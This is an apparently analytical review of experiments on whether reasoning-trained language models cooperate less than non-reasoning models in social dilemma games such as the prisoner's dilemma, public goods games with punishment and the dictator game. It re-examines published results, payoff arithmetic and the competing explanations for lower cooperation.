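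DeepSeek's list of training data gives little support, at least for R1, to the idea that reasoning training instils a competitive outlook. The mathematics, coding, science and logic problems on the list have correct answers but no opponent to beat. A model trained on them may learn to look for a correct answer in a social dilemma too, and it could settle on keeping because keeping always earns more. This would produce the same defection without any competitive outlook, and the experiments cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

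### Punishing others

Cooperation can also depend on players' willingness to punish non-cooperators. Punishment is itself a social dilemma, because the whole group benefits but only the punisher gives something up. Li and Shirado tested willingness to punish in three more games.

In the ultimatum game, the model played the responder and stated the smallest share of 100 points it would accept. In second-party punishment, the model had given 50 points to a partner who gave nothing back, and could spend 6 points to take 30 from that partner. In third-party punishment, the model saw one player take points from another, and could again spend 6 points to take 30 from the offender. A player who cared only about its own points in a single round would never spend points to punish and would accept any positive offer.

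| Model | Ultimatum game: average minimum share accepted | Second-party: punished in 100 trials | Third-party: punished in 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 13 | 98 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 6.8% | 4 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.2% | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 7.6% | 74 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.0% | 90 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 21.9% | 79 | 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20.1% | 92 | 97 |
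| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 22.1% | 74 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.5% | 96 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking on | 21.2% | 57 | 59 |

All five reasoning models punished a partner less often than their non-reasoning counterparts did. The rate of third-party punishment was lower with reasoning in the OpenAI, Google and Qwen pairs but slightly higher in the DeepSeek and Claude pairs. In the ultimatum game, R1 and Claude with thinking on demanded larger shares than their counterparts, but the differences between GPT-4o and o1 and between the two Gemini models were not statistically significant.

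DeepSeek-R1's results don't fit well with the idea that reasoning makes a model maximise its own points. It never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma or the public goods game, yet it spent points to punish an offender in all 100 third-party games, where it had lost nothing. It also gave away more than a quarter of its points in the dictator game. R1 may have followed a different rule in each situation, such as keeping its points when others might do the same and acting against an obvious wrong.

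GPT-4o's choices were also inconsistent. It punished a stranger 98 times but a partner who had failed to return its gift only 13 times, although the cost was the same. The wording may be one reason, since the stranger "took" points from someone while the partner "didn't give" any.

These games also help test for position bias, because Option A was always to punish, just as it was always to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and public goods game. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose Option A at least 96 times out of 100 in all four games, and Claude with thinking off did so at least 92 times. A habit of picking the first option would produce the same results. That habit would not explain GPT-4o, which rarely punished its partner, or DeepSeek-V3, which usually chose Option B in the prisoner's dilemma and Option A in the punishment games. For Gemini, the 17.6-point fall in the dictator game is better evidence.

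### One wording for each game

Li and Shirado used essentially one prompt for each game. Running it 100 times measures how much a model's answers vary for that prompt, but not how they would change with different wording. The significance tests have the same limit, so even a very small p-value does not show that a result would hold if the prompt were reworded.

Other experiments suggest that rewording can matter a great deal. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma as a strategic player who wants the highest payoff. They gave it the same description as prose, as a bulleted list and as a table. The format alone changed its cooperation rate by as much as 76 percentage points, the same as the gap between GPT-4o and o1 in the public goods game. For another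 of the four models they tested, the same change moved the rate by only 1 point.

That comparison overstates the risk for Li and Shirado's one-shot games. Their prompts did not assign the models a personality, and a small change in the first move cannot build up when there is only one round. But the result shows that some models can be much more sensitive to format than others. Wording could therefore affect a reasoning model and its counterpart differently, and a single prompt may exaggerate or hide the gap between them.

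Gemini 2.0 Flash was erratic across the wordings that Einwiller and colleagues tried, so the average gift of 47.3 per cent that Li and Shirado found for it may depend on their prompt. DeepSeek-V3 was steady in the same tests, which makes the drop from V3 to R1's 27.6 per cent more convincing.

The abstract style of the prompts may matter more than their exact wording. Li and Shirado described the games in points, with no story, and added that "preferable strategies, trust level, and future interaction" were uncertain. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) gave models 490 prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs and no context, and the vast majority of the models defected. It also added explicit payoffs to realistic scenarios based on the prisoner's dilemma and on chicken, a game in which both players do worst if neither gives way. Averaged over 14 models, the share of choices that matched a Nash equilibrium rose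 by 7.7 percentage points, while the share that gave the best total outcome fell by 10.6 percentage points.

Prompts that give only the payoffs may therefore lead models to treat a dilemma as a game theory exercise. Reasoning models are better equipped to solve such exercises, so Li and Shirado's prompts may show the gap in cooperation at its largest.

The main comparisons also kept the amount at stake fixed. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (2026) covers ten models with different reasoning abilities. Four were always more generous than people, two were always less generous, and the other four were more generous at some stakes and less generous at others. Li and Shirado found that stakes had a modest effect on o1, which contributed more often in the public goods game when it had more points. Keeping the points earns more at any stake, so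 a player concerned only with its own points in that round would not have changed its choice.

Even with these caveats, the direction of the result is clear for these prompts, since it held in five model families and in three games with different rules. The size of the effect is much less certain. Different set-ups have also produced the opposite result for some of the same models, as in the study where R1 cooperated more than V3.

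### Groups of GPT-4o and o1

If reasoning models defect because they understand the game better, they might earn more when they play it repeatedly. Li and Shirado tested this with a ten-round public goods game. They ran 100 games with each possible mix of GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four. Each player received 100 new points every round and could see everyone's earlier choices and earnings, but did not know how many rounds there would be.

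Groups of four GPT-4o players kept contributing at a very high rate, while groups of four o1 players contributed only about 20 per cent of the time. Li and Shirado report average total payoffs of 3,932 and 740 points. These must be the group's gains beyond the points it was given, because four players who never contributed would still hold 4,000 points after ten rounds. If everyone always contributed, the group would gain another 4,000, so the GPT-4o groups achieved about 98 per cent of the possible gain and the o1 groups about 19 per cent. Including the points they were given, the GPT-4o groups finished with 7,932 points and the o1 groups with 4,740, a difference of about two-thirds rather than the more than fivefold difference between the published figures.

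In mixed groups, o1 tended to earn more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions. The preprint states this without qualification, but the published version adds that it held at least in the early rounds. This advantage follows from the rules, because everyone in a group receives the same share of the pool, so a player who keeps its points ends the round with 100 more than one who contributes. Whichever model contributes less will earn more than its partners, whether or not it has reasoned well. Under the same rules, each missing contribution lowers the group's total earnings by 100 points.

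When GPT-4o played with o1, it began at its usual high rate of cooperation but contributed less and less, and its decline was steeper in groups with more o1 players. The o1 players became somewhat more cooperative when they played with GPT-4o, but not enough to offset GPT-4o's decline. In groups with two of each, the overall cooperation rate started at 57.5 per cent and settled below 50 per cent.

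GPT-4o's response limits what o1 can gain from free-riding. Suppose that a single o1 player contributes 20 per cent of the time and its three GPT-4o partners contribute at a rate *g*. Its expected payoff per round is

100 + 50 × 3*g* − 50 × 0.2 = 90 + 150*g*

A player in a group made up only of GPT-4o earned about 198 points per round. The o1 player therefore earns more than that only while its partners contribute more than about 72 per cent of the time. Below that rate, it would have been better off cooperating in a cooperative group, even if it still earns more than its partners. Li and Shirado found that repeated play eroded this advantage.

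A non-reasoning model can also have this effect on a group. DeepSeek-V3 contributed in 23 of its 100 one-shot public goods games, compared with 20 for o1, so GPT-4o would probably have reduced its contributions in much the same way if it had played with V3.

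## Free-riding in a public goods game with rewards and punishments

In Li and Shirado's repeated games, a player whose partners kept their points could respond only by contributing less. Real groups often have other options, such as paying to punish free-riders or to reward contributors. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues let language models choose each round whether to join a group with these options. The non-reasoning models contributed more than the reasoning models and never free-rode.

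### Rules and payoffs

Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy chose between a sanctioning group and a sanction-free group, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group's pool. The simulation multiplied each pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members.

Every copy then received another 20 tokens, which members of the sanctioning group could spend on each other. Each token spent on a reward added 1 token to the recipient's earnings, and each token spent on a punishment took 3 from the target's. The copies could not talk to each other. They saw everyone's recent choices and earnings, but their labels changed each round, so they could not retaliate against a particular partner in later rounds.

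When all seven players are in one group, each token a player contributes returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to that player. If everyone contributes the full 20 tokens, each player ends the round with 52 tokens, 32 from the pool and 20 unspent. If nobody contributes, each ends with 40. Smaller groups return more per token, and a player alone in a group gets back 1.6 tokens for each one it contributes. One copy of OpenAI's o1-preview calculated this return and gave it as a reason to contribute everything.

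Punishment can make free-riding unprofitable. In a group of seven, a player saves about 15.4 tokens by contributing nothing instead of 20. If each of the other six spends one token to punish the free-rider, it loses 18.

But players have to pay to punish. Suppose a player spends 3 tokens on punishing a free-rider, who then contributes 10 tokens more in the next round. The pool pays out 16 more tokens, or about 2.3 per member. The punisher is still down 0.7 tokens, while the five bystanders gain 2.3 each at no cost. If the improvement lasts for several rounds, the punisher comes out ahead, but it would have gained more if someone else had paid. Economists call this incentive to leave punishment to others a second-order dilemma.

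Rewards only move tokens between players, whereas each punishment token destroys four. The average earnings per round are therefore

average earnings = 40 + 0.6 × average contribution − 4 × punishment tokens per player

### Contributions and free-riding

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested four non-reasoning models and three reasoning models. They tested one of the reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. They ran five games in each condition, except for o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini, which they ran once each because of the cost. A contribution of 5 tokens or fewer counted as free-riding.

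| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Decisions to free-ride | Choices of the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98.5% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 58.9% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69.3% | 28.0% | 0.60 | 39.8 |
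| o1-preview (reasoning, one game) | 9.2 | 51.4% | 47.6% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 7.2% | 42.9% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning, one game) | 12.6 | 29.5% | 70.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |

Every non-reasoning model contributed more on average than every reasoning model, but the two groups were less clearly separated on the other measures. The reasoning model o3-mini, at medium reasoning effort, never free-rode and always chose the sanctioning group, while the non-reasoning model GPT-4o-mini chose that group only 59 per cent of the time.

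DeepSeek-V3 behaved very differently here than in Li and Shirado's one-shot public goods game, where it contributed in only 23 of 100 trials. The repeated rounds, the sanctions or the option to give only some of its tokens could each explain the difference. Several models in this experiment often gave exactly half their tokens, which was not possible in Li and Shirado's all-or-nothing game.

### People in the same kind of game

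The rules come from an experiment that Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach published in *Science* in 2006. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) describes the experiment in detail. In each of seven sessions, 12 people played 30 rounds with the same token amounts, multiplier and sanctions. The share of players who chose the sanctioning group rose from 36.9 per cent in the first round to 92.9 per cent in the last.

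Members of the sanctioning group punished each other so much in the first round that they earned 38.1 tokens, compared with 44.4 in the sanction-free group. From the fifth round on, however, high contributors in the sanctioning group earned more than free-riders in the sanction-free group, and people moved to where earnings were higher.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare the models' average contributions with a human figure of 18.3 tokens and conclude that the best non-reasoning models matched or exceeded people. That figure is the average for the sanctioning group only; members of the sanction-free group contributed 2.9 tokens. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 9.3 tokens per person in the first round and 18 in the last. A fair human average over 15 rounds would therefore be lower than 18.3, which would narrow the gap between people and the reasoning models.

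The figures for choosing the sanctioning group have a similar problem, since the 92.9 per cent for people is from the last round and the models' figures cover all rounds. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Llama chose that group almost every time from the start, so they did not come to prefer it over time, as people did.

Results also vary among human groups. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. The original result met all their replication criteria in five of the laboratories. In the last round, the average contribution in the sanctioning group ranged from 10.7 tokens in Valencia to 19.8 in Zurich, a range that includes most of the models' averages.

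### Why the models rewarded more than they punished

People used 1.66 punishment tokens for every reward token, while every model gave more rewards than punishments. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest that the models may not understand deterrence. A simpler explanation for the non-reasoning models is that they had nobody to punish, because none of them free-rode. A low ratio of punishments to rewards in a group without free-riders is weak evidence of how its members would treat one.

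The ratio also doesn't show how much the models punished. By the earnings formula above, Llama's average contribution should have brought in about 51 tokens per round, but its copies earned 46.8. If the simulation followed its stated rules, the copies each spent about one punishment token per round. The ratio stayed low because they gave so many rewards.

At high effort, o3-mini contributed more than any other reasoning model but earned only 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 it would have earned if no copy had ever contributed or punished. By the same calculation, its contributions should have brought in about 47.5 tokens, so it must have used between two and three punishment tokens per player per round. The group was willing to enforce a norm, but it lost more to punishment than it gained from cooperating.

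People punished about as heavily in the first round, when the formula implies roughly 2.4 tokens per member of the sanctioning group. By the last round they had almost stopped, because the threat of punishment was enough to keep nearly everyone contributing. In Gürerk's analysis, people raised their next contribution by about 0.44 tokens for each punishment token they received, while rewards had no significant effect. In a separate experiment, contributions in groups that could only reward started fairly high and then declined.

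Punishment sustained cooperation among people, but rewards probably did not do the same among the models, since GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 never free-rode in the first place. Later tests suggest that models also respond to punishment differently from people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that adding a punishment stage to a public goods game did not increase cooperation among models of any size tested.

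### Four patterns over time

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sorted the models into four patterns according to how their contributions changed over the 15 rounds:

- increasingly cooperative: all four non-reasoning models
- increasingly defecting: o1-mini
- no change: o3-mini at low and medium effort
- unstable: o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort

Cooperation grew over the rounds. For example, one copy of Llama contributed 10 tokens in the first round, when it had no information about the others. It contributed 18 in the third round and all 20 by the sixth. As the others also raised their contributions, it cited their behaviour as a reason to give more.

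One copy of o1-mini also started in the sanctioning group and contributed 10 tokens. It reported ending the first round with about −10.7 tokens because other copies had punished it. The punishment must have been very heavy, since a player who contributes half its tokens in a group that does the same would normally end with 46. The copy then moved to the sanction-free group, contributed nothing in the second round and was still free-riding in the tenth.

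In this example, o1-mini started by contributing and left the sanctioning group after enforcement lowered its payoff, which complicates the idea that it simply worked out that free-riding pays. Many people also avoided the sanctioning group at first, but high contributors stayed in it long enough to make it profitable. With o1-mini, the sanction-free group became dominant instead.

In the game that the researchers quote from, all seven copies of o3-mini at medium effort joined the sanctioning group, contributed 10 tokens in every round and used no sanctions. Each earned 46 tokens per round. They could each have earned 52 if all had contributed everything, but no copy tried a higher amount. The copies seem to have been matching what the others did in the previous round, rather than free-riding or cooperating fully.

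The unstable pattern has the weakest support because each of its two conditions had only one game. The o1-preview game contained 105 contribution decisions, but these were not independent, since each copy could see what the others had done. A second game might have gone quite differently. The copy quoted from that game left the sanctioning group in the fourth round for a safe 40 tokens, returned in the eighth, and earned 66 in the ninth. It earned more than full cooperation pays only because other copies had given it 19 reward tokens.

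### What the models gave as their reasons

The prompts asked every model to explain each decision, and GPT-4o sorted the explanations into 15 categories, though an explanation could belong to more than one. When deciding how much to contribute, the increasingly cooperative models argued for cooperation in 91.5 per cent of their explanations, compared with 28.1 per cent for o1-mini. o1-mini referred to a Nash equilibrium or similar self-interested reasoning in 35.9 per cent of its explanations and to free-riding in 28.3 per cent, compared with 3.6 and 0.1 per cent for the increasingly cooperative models.

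Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe this as a contrast between prosocial and self-interested reasoning. But the cooperative models' explanations also referred to their own payoffs. Economic reasons appeared in 86.4 per cent of their explanations for contributing, close to o1-mini's 92 per cent. Both groups' explanations often stated the same goal but different ways to reach it.

Llama, for example, said that giving all 20 tokens would maximise the project's earnings and, "by extension, my own payoff". This is wrong for that round, because each token it gave returned only 0.23. It could be right over several rounds if a high contribution encouraged others to contribute or brought rewards, which Llama also mentioned. If some of its cooperation comes from misjudging the single-round payoff, a model that is better at arithmetic could contribute less without giving less weight to the group's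 interests.

The explanations are weak evidence of what caused the choices. In one round, o1-preview explained why it would contribute all 20 tokens and then contributed 10. OpenAI's reasoning models also do most of their reasoning in text that the company hides from users, so their stated reasons are at best a summary of it. Each copy also saw its own explanations from the last five rounds, which may have led it to repeat them. That would fit the nearly identical explanations from o3-mini at medium effort.

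Some of the published percentages are also doubtful. For o1-mini's contribution decisions, fear of retaliation appears in 26.8 per cent of explanations, but risk management, the broader category that contains it, appears in only 6.3 per cent. The same 26.8 per cent is listed for two other patterns, so it may be a pooled figure. The percentages for cooperative arguments and free-riding are more credible because they differ between the patterns and come with confidence intervals. They help describe the patterns by showing that the models justified their choices in different terms, but they don't establish a motive.

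### Whether reasoning explains the gap

All three reasoning models came from OpenAI, so the study cannot show whether other developers' reasoning models would behave the same way. It included DeepSeek-V3 but not its reasoning counterpart, R1. Among the OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both contributed more than any of the reasoning models. That narrows the possible causes, but no two models in the study differ only in whether they reason.

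The comparison of o3-mini at three effort settings is the closest the study comes to isolating reasoning, because only the effort changes. Average contributions rose with effort, from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6, whereas they would have fallen if more reasoning simply meant less cooperation. Free-riding did not follow the same trend, though. At high effort, o3-mini gave at least 15 tokens in 66 per cent of its decisions and 5 or fewer in 30 per cent, while at the lower settings it mostly gave about half. Since the high-effort figures come from one game, even the rise in the average is uncertain.

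The prompts also make the contrast between reasoning and non-reasoning models less clear, because they asked every model to write its reasons before its choice. The prompt for choosing a group even told models to reason deeply about the best strategy. In Li and Shirado's one-shot game, asking GPT-4o to reason step by step cut its contributions by more than half. In this repeated game, GPT-4o wrote its reasons in every round and never free-rode, so written reasoning does not always lead a model to defect. A model that expects more rounds may reason about those too.

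Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues varied the multiplier, the cost and effect of punishment, and the number of tokens to test whether the results depended on the details of the game. They tested only Llama and o1-mini, with one game per variation. Llama contributed between 86 and 95 per cent of its tokens in every variation, and o1-mini between 7 and 50 per cent. Raising the multiplier to 2.5 increased the return per token from 0.23 to 0.36 in a group of seven, yet o1-mini's average contribution fell from 5.4 to 1.4 tokens. People usually contribute more when the return is higher, but one game is too few to show that o1-mini reliably does the opposite.

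Another check presented the game as a community project in which members "invest". Llama's free-riding hardly changed, while o1-mini's fell from 69.3 to 45.7 per cent of decisions. The new prompts also asked for the choice before the explanation and mentioned the community's success, so the story may not have caused the drop. The gap between the two models remained in all these checks, which is good evidence that they play this game differently, but much weaker evidence about reasoning models in general.

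In another game with punishment, there was no gap in cooperation between reasoning-trained and other models. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview in a public goods game with a multiplier of 4. Cooperation was 0 per cent without communication, but the models coordinated perfectly when they could exchange messages.

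## What thinking before answering changes

Written reasoning sharply lowered GPT-4o's contributions in Li and Shirado's one-shot game but did not make the model free-ride in the repeated game in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. Reasoning could have lowered cooperation in the one-shot games for at least three reasons, all of which would produce the same cooperation rates.

### Three accounts of lower cooperation

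On the calculation account, a model that answers at once may miss that keeping its points earns more, a mistake that a few lines of arithmetic would correct. On the goal account, the model can already tell which option earns more, but reasoning leads it to treat the prompt as a problem with a score to maximise, and to assume that the score is its own. On the weight account, reasoning makes the model give less weight to what others receive, however it interprets the prompt.

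A simple formula makes the differences clearer. Suppose that cooperating costs a player *c* points and brings the other players *b* points in total, and that the player values each of their points at *w* of its own. It gains from cooperating, by its own standard, when

*w* × *b* > *c*

In Li and Shirado's public goods game, a player who gives loses 50 points and the others gain 150, so a player should give if *w* is above one third. In their prisoner's dilemma, the giver loses 100 points and the other player gains 200, so *w* must be above one half. On the calculation account, the model that answers at once has the wrong value for *c*. On the goal account, *w* depends on the prompt and drops to zero when the model treats the game as an exercise in scoring points. On the weight account, *w* is lower whatever the prompt.

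The accounts lead to different predictions. If calculation is the explanation, a model that answers immediately should often be wrong about which option pays more, and reasoning should raise cooperation wherever cooperating is also the selfish choice. If the goal is the explanation, adding one sentence about what the player wants should change the model's choices even though the payoffs stay the same. A non-reasoning model told to earn as much as it can should then play much like a reasoning model. If the weight is the explanation, the gap between the two kinds of model should persist however the prompt is worded, even when it does not resemble a game theory exercise.

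The dictator game suggests that calculation doesn't fully explain why reasoning models give less. All five of Li and Shirado's reasoning models gave less than their non-reasoning counterparts in that game, even though it takes no arithmetic to see that giving away points leaves fewer for oneself. Calculation could still explain part of the drop in the public goods game, where it is less obvious that giving reduces a player's own points.

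Choices in a single game rarely separate a low *w* from a poor calculation. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, propose a way to estimate both at once. Their model of a player values its own earnings, its partner's earnings, the gap between them and an environmental outcome. It also includes five ways of departing from the best choice:

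- choosing inconsistently between options of similar value
- discounting later rounds
- looking only one round ahead
- repeating the previous action
- occasionally choosing at random

The researchers fitted this model to the choices of three language models in three social dilemmas, with 500 scenarios for each game. The prompts stated the rule the partner followed, so the players did not have to guess what the partner would do. A fit from one dilemma helped predict choices in the others. Standard tests of social preferences, many of which ask a player to divide money, did not consistently predict play in the dilemmas. A small gift in a dictator game may therefore be a poor guide to the weight a model gives others elsewhere. Most players had assigned personas, however, so the consistency between dilemmas may partly come from the persona instructions.

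### Quick and slow decisions in people

Li and Shirado took their title from *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, a 2012 *Nature* article by Rand, Greene and Nowak that reported ten studies of people. In the main game, each member of a group of four received 40 cents, and the experimenters doubled whatever the members contributed. People who decided faster contributed more. To test whether speed was the cause, the researchers made some participants decide within ten seconds and others wait at least that long. Those under time pressure contributed more. In another study, people contributed more after writing about a time when intuition had served them well than after writing about the benefits of careful reasoning.

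Rand and colleagues explained the results by habit. Cooperation usually pays in daily life, where people meet again and have reputations to protect, so it becomes an automatic response. Deliberation lets people notice that a one-shot game with strangers is different.

In 2017, Bouwmeester and colleagues published a registered replication, for which 21 laboratories agreed on the method and analysis in advance. Across everyone assigned to the two conditions, people under time pressure contributed 0.4 percentage points less than people who had to wait. By the same calculation, they contributed 8.6 points more in the original data. The original analysis had left out people who broke the time limit. When the replication also left them out, people under time pressure contributed 10.4 points more than people who had to wait.

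That second figure is probably misleading, because it leaves out the people under time pressure who missed the deadline, about two-thirds of them. It therefore compares a quick minority with almost everyone in the waiting group. If quick people tend to be more generous, or to understand the game differently, they will contribute more even if time pressure has no effect.

Meta-analyses have not settled whether intuition makes people cooperate more. Rand's 2016 meta-analysis of 67 studies found 17.3 per cent more cooperation when the experiment favoured intuition, provided that cooperating could not benefit the player later. His 2019 update, with 91 experiments, also found a positive effect. Kvarven and colleagues (2020) analysed 82 experiments and found a much smaller effect, which was no longer detectable without the six experiments that told people to rely on emotion. Telling people to follow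 their feelings may also hint at what the experimenter wants, so the evidence that intuition generally increases cooperation is weak.

Even a well-established effect in people would show little about why language models change their choices. Hurried and unhurried people draw on the same experience but differ in how long they have to think. A model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token with thinking on or off, so answering at once doesn't put it under time pressure. Turning thinking on lets it write many more tokens, in a style that its developer may have trained separately on mathematics and code. Its quick answers may also come from chat training, which has no counterpart in the theory about human habits. The effects also differ in size, as GPT-4o's contributions fell from 96 to 33 per cent with 15 reasoning steps, while the original human effect was less than 10 percentage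 points when all participants were included.

The internal evidence does not match the human theory well either. Zhang and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, features linked to quick, associative tasks were most common in layers 13 to 20, and features linked to multi-step tasks in layers 21 to 26. The model runs all of these layers for every token, so it can use both kinds of feature without writing any reasoning. Fairness features were concentrated in the multi-step group, which Zhang and colleagues relate to a rival theory that human altruism requires self-control. They caution, however, that their two groups of features do not amount to human-like fast and slow thinking.

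Models can also resemble people in how they choose moves, yet lose to opponents that people beat. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) had six models play rock-paper-scissors under conditions taken from human experiments. Like people, many of the models changed their move according to whether they had just won or lost, but more rigidly. Against one bot with a simple fixed rule, people won an average of 6.4 more rounds than they lost, while the models lost 6.4 more than they won. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, lost 20 more than it won, and DeepSeek-V3 lost about 6 more, but R1 did better than V3 against a bot with a different rule.

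This result also limits the calculation account. Reasoning models can work out a payoff table they are given, but that doesn't make them better at every strategic task. In a one-shot social dilemma, the payoff table alone is enough to tell which option earns more.

### Changing the goal while the payoffs stay the same

An early experiment on goals used a model with no reasoning training. Phelps and Russell (2023), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, gave GPT-3.5 one of 15 role descriptions before it played a one-shot dictator game or six rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. An altruistic role might be a selfless philanthropist, a selfish one a cunning strategist and a competitive one a ruthless equities trader. The control prompts described a participant in a psychology experiment or a helpful assistant, or gave no role at all. The researchers also varied the labels, the order of the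 options and whether the model had to explain its choice. They scored cooperation from 0 to 1:

| Role | Dictator game | Repeated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Cooperative | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Control | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Selfish | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Competitive | 0.03 | 0.34 |

The role descriptions moved the average score in the dictator game from almost nothing to nearly half, although they did not mention the payoffs. A model with no reasoning training could therefore play about as selfishly as any reasoning model when given a selfish role. Scores varied less in the prisoner's dilemma, which makes sense because even a selfish player may cooperate to encourage its partner to cooperate over six rounds.

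The control score was low, although chat models usually give away close to half. Phelps and Russell's prompt for the dictator game said that the object was to earn money for oneself, which may have lowered giving even without an assigned personality, as the goal account predicts. The comparison with other studies is loose, since their wording and answer options were different.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of such a sentence. It tested five models in a game about avoiding a shared disaster. Six copies of a model each start with 40 units and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributes at least 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, they lose everything with probability *p*.

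If every player contributes an equal share of the target, each gives 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps an average of 40 × (1 − *p*). Reaching the target therefore benefits the group only when *p* is above one half. When *p* is zero, there is no disaster to prevent, so contributing costs the player money and helps no one.

Huynh and colleagues first ran the game with a prompt about a "climate account" and a target the group "must" reach. They then replaced this language with neutral wording, and finally added that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". With *p* at zero, the average contributions were:

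| Model | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording with stated goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

Removing the moral language made little difference, but stating the goal almost eliminated contributions from Claude and Gemini and greatly reduced Qwen's. This test used non-reasoning versions of Qwen and Grok, so the fall in Qwen's contributions did not depend on a thinking mode.

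The contributions under the first two prompts also show that a contribution can be a poor measure of concern for others, since four of the models paid into a fund that protected nobody. They may have been following a rule such as "pay your share". If reasoning makes a model drop that rule, it could contribute less without giving any less weight to others' interests.

Huynh and colleagues also asked the models, in separate calls, whether contributing a fair share or contributing nothing would earn more on average. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk changed, but in the game they contributed about the same at low and high risk. This is hard to reconcile with the calculation account, at least for these models, because they could identify the option that would earn more and still did not choose it. However, a model that can answer the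 question directly may not make the same calculation while playing, and reasoning might prompt it to do so.

Most of the models did not consistently maximise their own payoff when told to. With a 10 per cent risk of disaster, Claude and Gemini contributed about 20 units each. Only GPT-5.6 Luna switched in the expected direction, from 7.7 units at 10 per cent risk to 20.1 at 90 per cent. A player who strongly disliked risk might contribute to avoid even a small chance of losing everything, so contributions at low risk are weaker evidence of a fixed rule than those at zero risk. Huynh and colleagues tested only one wording of the selfish goal and did not test an instruction to maximise the group's payoff.

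An instruction to cooperate can also have the opposite effect. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that in a prisoner's dilemma, Qwen3-235B cooperated 7.2 per cent of the time with a cooperative persona and 79.8 per cent with a selfish one. Grok 4.20 showed a smaller reversal. The likely reason is that in the traditional story of two arrested suspects, "cooperating" could mean staying loyal to one's partner or helping the police. A low cooperation rate may therefore come from a model that is trying to cooperate with the police.

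Reasoning models may be especially sensitive to how far ahead a prompt tells them to look. *SODE* (2026) reports that they often calculated the expected payoff of a single round and defected, even though the game continued and defecting lowered their later payoffs. When the prompt emphasised the long term, they cooperated more consistently with generous partners, while instruction-tuned models, which had no reasoning training, behaved much as before. Giving less weight to other players' payoffs would not explain this, since the new prompt changed only the period over which the models considered their own payoffs.

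Another way to test the weight account is to let agents help others without losing anything themselves. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents complete tasks for revenue and can send each other information that others need. Sending it doesn't change the sender's own revenue, and the prompt instructs every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. An agent that puts any positive weight on others' revenue should share, and so should an agent that simply follows the instruction. A purely selfish agent would be indifferent, so discovering a dominant strategy can't explain why a capable model would withhold information. It may have put its own tasks first despite the instruction, or failed to coordinate.

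### Agents that act for a user

A model in an experiment plays for points that belong to nobody, but an agent that books a trip or negotiates a price acts for a user, whose interests it should presumably put ahead of a stranger's. Some selfishness on the user's behalf may be appropriate, so it matters what people think such an agent should do.

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,153 people in Britain to judge every way of dividing £10 in a dictator game. Half judged divisions made by a person, and the rest judged divisions made by a language model on a person's behalf. Participants rated how socially appropriate each division was and could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer, a method that encourages people to report the shared norm rather than just their own opinion.

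People rated an equal split as the most appropriate whether a person or a model made the decision. But they rated the model's decision lower than a person's for all eight of the eleven divisions that gave the recipient £7 or less. The differences ranged from 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, and were larger for divisions that favoured the user. By this standard, acting for a user doesn't justify keeping everything for that user. If a reasoning model assumes it should maximise its own side's score, most people would reject that assumption.

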